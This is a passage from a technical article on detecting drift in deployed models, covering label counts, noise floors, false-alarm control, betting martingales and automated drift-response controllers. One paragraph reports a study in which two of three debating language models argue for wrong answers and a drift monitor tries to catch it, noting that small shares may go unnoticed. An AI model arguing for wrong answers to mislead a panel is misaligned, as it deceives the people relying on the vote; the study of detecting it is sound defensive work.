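| Refitted decoder now | 0.95 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.26 | 0.56 ± 0.26 | 1.34 ± 0.19 | 1.34 ± 0.19 |

The frozen decoder fails only on eastbound parcels. Refitting improves their score at the expense of westbound ones, which suggests that the codes no longer separate the two regions. (The intervals in the last row leave out the luck involved in refitting.)

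Refitting is easy for the depot because it has only four codes. With a 512-number vector, two diagnoses and 3,500 labelled patients, each refitted decoder trains on 2,800 patients, and the extra loss from refitting is about 0.13 bits by the textbook approximation. The refitted decoder could then do worse than the frozen one even when nothing has changed. If the operator reduces the vector to 20 numbers, using a projection chosen from labelled data at release, the extra loss falls to about 0.005 bits, but the refitted decoder could miss information that later moves to other directions.

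### How many labels does it take?

To compare the average loss in two windows, the operator needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

labelled cases in each window. Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss per case and Δ is the rise to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At the depot, σ is 1.43 bits at release, because nine parcels in ten have a loss of 0.15 bits and the tenth has a loss of 4.91. With σ at 1.5 bits, the numbers are:

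| Rise in loss (bits) | Labelled cases in each window |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14,100 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 0.2 | 880 |
| 0.5 | 140 |

Detecting half the rise takes four times as many labels. Severe faults need far fewer. For example, dust on the lens adds 0.95 bits and raises the standard deviation to 2.2 bits, but about 60 parcels per window are still enough to detect it.

Rises are harder to detect in small groups. If 5% of patients have a disease, 3,500 labelled patients include about 175 who have it. Assuming the same standard deviation, the monitor could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.45 bits or more among them.

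If the operator scores enough labelled cases at release to estimate the original loss almost exactly, each later window needs half as many labels, or about 1,770 to detect a rise of 0.1 bits. The number can fall further if the operator can measure the same cases before and after a change. When the two losses have a correlation of 0.8, about 700 cases are enough, because most of the variation between cases cancels.

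With a frozen encoder, however, the loss on a fixed set of stored images would be identical every month, even if the world had changed. Stored images can still expose a software fault or a silent update. To check the camera, the depot would have to photograph the same objects repeatedly, for instance by keeping 700 test parcels with known addresses and photographing them every month. This would reveal dust on the lens but not the shared stickers, because the test parcels would still have their old ones.

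### The noise floor

The noise floor is the score a monitor gives when nothing has changed between the two windows it compares. For a difference in average loss, these scores centre on zero and have a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With 500 labels per window, the loss will seem to rise or fall by more than 0.1 bits in about 29% of comparisons even though nothing has changed. Relative entropy and other distances between distributions can't be negative, so sampling noise raises their floor above zero.

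Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, measured such a floor for a panel of three language models that debate a question and then vote. Their program uses labelled questions to estimate how often each model supports each answer when a given answer is correct. The drift score is the average total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the estimates from two windows. This score isn't an entropy, but the calibration works the same way.

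The score between two halves of a clean window was 0.033. Stan and Napoletano then replaced some of the debates in a window with debates in which two of the three models argued for wrong answers.

| Share of debates with hostile models | Drift score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.358 |

At 10%, the score was barely above the floor, and Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that a change in less than about a tenth of the window could go unnoticed. They also note that half-size windows are noisier than full ones, so the true floor is probably a little lower. A single floor value isn't enough to determine how often an alarm would go off by mistake, so the operator needs scores from many pairs of unchanged windows and can set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of those scores.

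The pairs of no-change windows should come from different weeks, because randomly splitting one week's data hides ordinary variation over time, such as a different mix of patients at weekends. With 3,500 labels per window and no variation except sampling noise, 95% of no-change differences fall within 0.07 bits of zero. If a healthy model's true loss also varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, that range widens to 0.16 bits, and adding labels to each window would barely narrow it.

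### The cost of looking often

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% with monthly tests and 93% with weekly tests. Tests that share a reference window are partly correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat, but testing each state separately raises them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests a year, each one has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and detecting a rise of 0.1 bits takes about 7,700 labels per window instead of 3,500. The operator also has to decide the number of tests in advance, because recalculating an ordinary test after every new label and stopping at the first significant result will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually.

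Factories have long used control charts for this problem. One common type tracks a moving average,

A_t = (1 − λ) A_{t−1} + λ L_t

where L_t is this week's average loss and λ is the weight of the newest week. With 100 labels a week, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 0.15 bits. If λ is 0.1, the chart's standard deviation settles at 0.034 bits, so a limit three standard deviations above the release loss allows a rise of about 0.1 bits. Such a chart will still give a false alarm eventually. The operator chooses how long it should run, on average, before that happens.

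The choice of baseline matters more than the smoothing. Suppose the loss rises by 0.005 bits every week. A chart that compares A_t with the release loss should raise an alarm after about 30 weeks. Some monitors instead compare each new week with the moving average, so that seasonal changes don't trigger them. The average then follows the drift upwards, and the gap between them settles at

0.005 / λ = 0.05 bits

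which is a third of one week's sampling noise. After two years the loss has risen by 0.52 bits, but no single week stands out. Shikhman's retraining trigger, which compares relative entropy with its own running average, has the same weakness. Keeping the release loss as a second, fixed baseline avoids it.

### Betting that something has changed

A betting martingale lets the operator check for change after every case without raising the false-alarm rate. The program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each case that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair and the total doesn't grow on average. If the operator sets the alarm at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, however long monitoring continues.

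Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, apply this to predictive entropy. Their method needs no labels, and it adjusts the model as well as monitoring it:

1. Run the original model on unlabelled inputs held back from the source data, and record the predictive entropy of each output.
2. For each new input, calculate the predictive entropy Z and its rank u, the share of recorded entropies that are no higher. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
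3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The program chooses the stake ε, between −2 and 2, from earlier inputs before it sees u. A positive stake is a bet that entropy has risen.
4. Use the stake to calculate a corrected rank, Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u, and look up the recorded entropy at that rank.
5. Adjust the network's normalisation layers slightly, to bring Z closer to that entropy.

For example, if ε is 1 and the new entropy has a rank of 0.9, the wealth grows by 40% and the corrected rank is 0.855. When nothing has changed, ε stays near zero, so the model hardly changes.

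The wealth's maximum growth rate depends on the size of the change. Suppose high ranks become more common, so that u has a probability density of 2u. With the best possible stake, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.19 nats per input on average, and the wealth reaches the alarm threshold after about 16 inputs. That growth rate equals the relative entropy between the new and old distributions of u.

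Bar and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial faults such as blur. At the highest severity, the method raised one image classifier's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best of four methods that minimise entropy. With a second classifier, it beat the best alternative by only 0.3 percentage points. A known danger of minimising entropy is that a model can reach the minimum by giving the same answer to every input with full confidence. In a simple two-class example, the model did this even when the data had not changed.

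The method shares the limits of any alarm based on predictive entropy. Bar and colleagues assume that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, and they warn that a change in the mix of classes could trigger unnecessary adaptation. The bet is also only on the average rank, so the expected wealth would not grow if very high and very low entropies both became more common while the average rank stayed at 0.5.

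Adaptation can also silence the alarm without solving the problem. The new scanner described earlier doubled every code and made the decoder 98% confident in answers that were right 70% of the time. If entropy matching exactly undid the doubling, predictive entropy would return to 0.53 bits, its value at release, and the wealth would stop growing. The log loss would fall from 1.76 to 1.05 bits, but accuracy would still be 70%. An operator who adapts a model this way still needs audited labels and has to remember that the model's encoder is no longer frozen.

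### Tracking the loss itself

With a flow of audited labels, the program can bet on errors instead of entropies. Suppose the depot tolerates an error rate of 10%. For each audited parcel, the program multiplies its wealth by

1 + ε(e − 0.1)

where e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If ε is 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10% or less, the wealth doesn't grow on average. When dust raises the rate to 30%, it reaches 20 after about 20 audited parcels.

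The stake has to suit the size of the change. If the error rate rose only to 15%, a stake of 2 would usually lose money, while the best stake, about 0.56, would raise the alarm after roughly 245 parcels. A large stake also delays the alarm when the change follows a quiet period. After 100 parcels at the normal error rate, the wealth would typically have fallen to about 0.00006, and the program would need around 84 dusty parcels to raise the alarm instead of 20. Learning the stake from recent cases, as Bar and colleagues do, reduces both problems.

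In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should ignore changes that do no substantial harm and should allow continuous checking. They use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. An operator can build one interval for the loss at release and another for the current loss, and raise an alarm when the second lies above the first by more than a set tolerance. If the loss is the error rate, neither the sale nor the flickering lamp at the depot would count as harmful.

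*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests for harm while controlling false alarms. Prediction-powered methods generally need fewer labels because they use a model's guesses for unlabelled cases and correct them with a few true labels. The paper tracks the average loss over the whole deployment, which responds slowly to late changes. After 1,000 parcels with a 10% error rate, a jump to 30% would have to last for 333 more parcels before the overall rate reached 15%.

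Methods for detecting a change at an unknown time avoid this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares confidence intervals computed forwards from the start of the data with those computed backwards from the newest case, and raises an alarm when they don't overlap. For harmful shifts, the expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

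### Responding to an alarm

Comparing the two decoder losses shows whether refitting the output layer should help, but an operator has other options. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* proposes automating the choice. Its program estimates the probability of each type of drift, looks up each action's expected benefit and subtracts a penalty for taking that action. The expected benefits come from simulated drift. A benefit of 1 means that the error rate after 150 time steps is 10 percentage points lower than without the action.

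| Action | Cost | Benefit under covariate shift | Benefit under concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the probabilities | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Pass cases to people | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Adapt to unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Buy labels | 0.05 each | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Under concept shift, when the inputs contain no sign of what has changed, adapting without labels helps less than half as much and buying labels helps three times as much.

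The program also labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit for the current error rate. If the limit exceeds 20%, the program passes cases to people and schedules either a rollback to an earlier version or retraining. The next table gives the results on a simulated stream of tissue images from several hospitals, where labels arrived 50 steps late. An unnecessary action is one taken when the error rate was already acceptable.

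| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Steps with unnecessary action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Controller without the label check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Controller with the label check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

These figures are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. They show the label check adding about a third to the controller's cost and reducing violations to zero. But the paper defines a violation as any time step with an error rate above 20%, and the recovery time as the number of steps until the rate is back at 20% or below, so the reported recovery time of 62 steps implies at least 62 violations.

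The label check could not have worked as described either. The paper adds a safety margin to the error rate in a sample of n labels:

margin = √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

The program requests at most 64 labels at a time. Even with δ at 0.05, the margin for 64 labels is 0.30, so the upper limit would exceed 20% even if the model had made no mistakes. To allow for repeated checks, the method uses a smaller δ, which starts at about 0.03 and shrinks at every step. Passing the check would therefore take about 180 labels with no model mistakes at the first step, and about 370 by the thousandth. The results must come from different settings or a different formula, so they are weak evidence for the controller's performance.

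The guarantee also requires the labels to come from a random sample of recent cases. For operators who would rather label suspicious cases, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* suggests setting aside a small share of the labels for random checks and using the rest for diagnosis.
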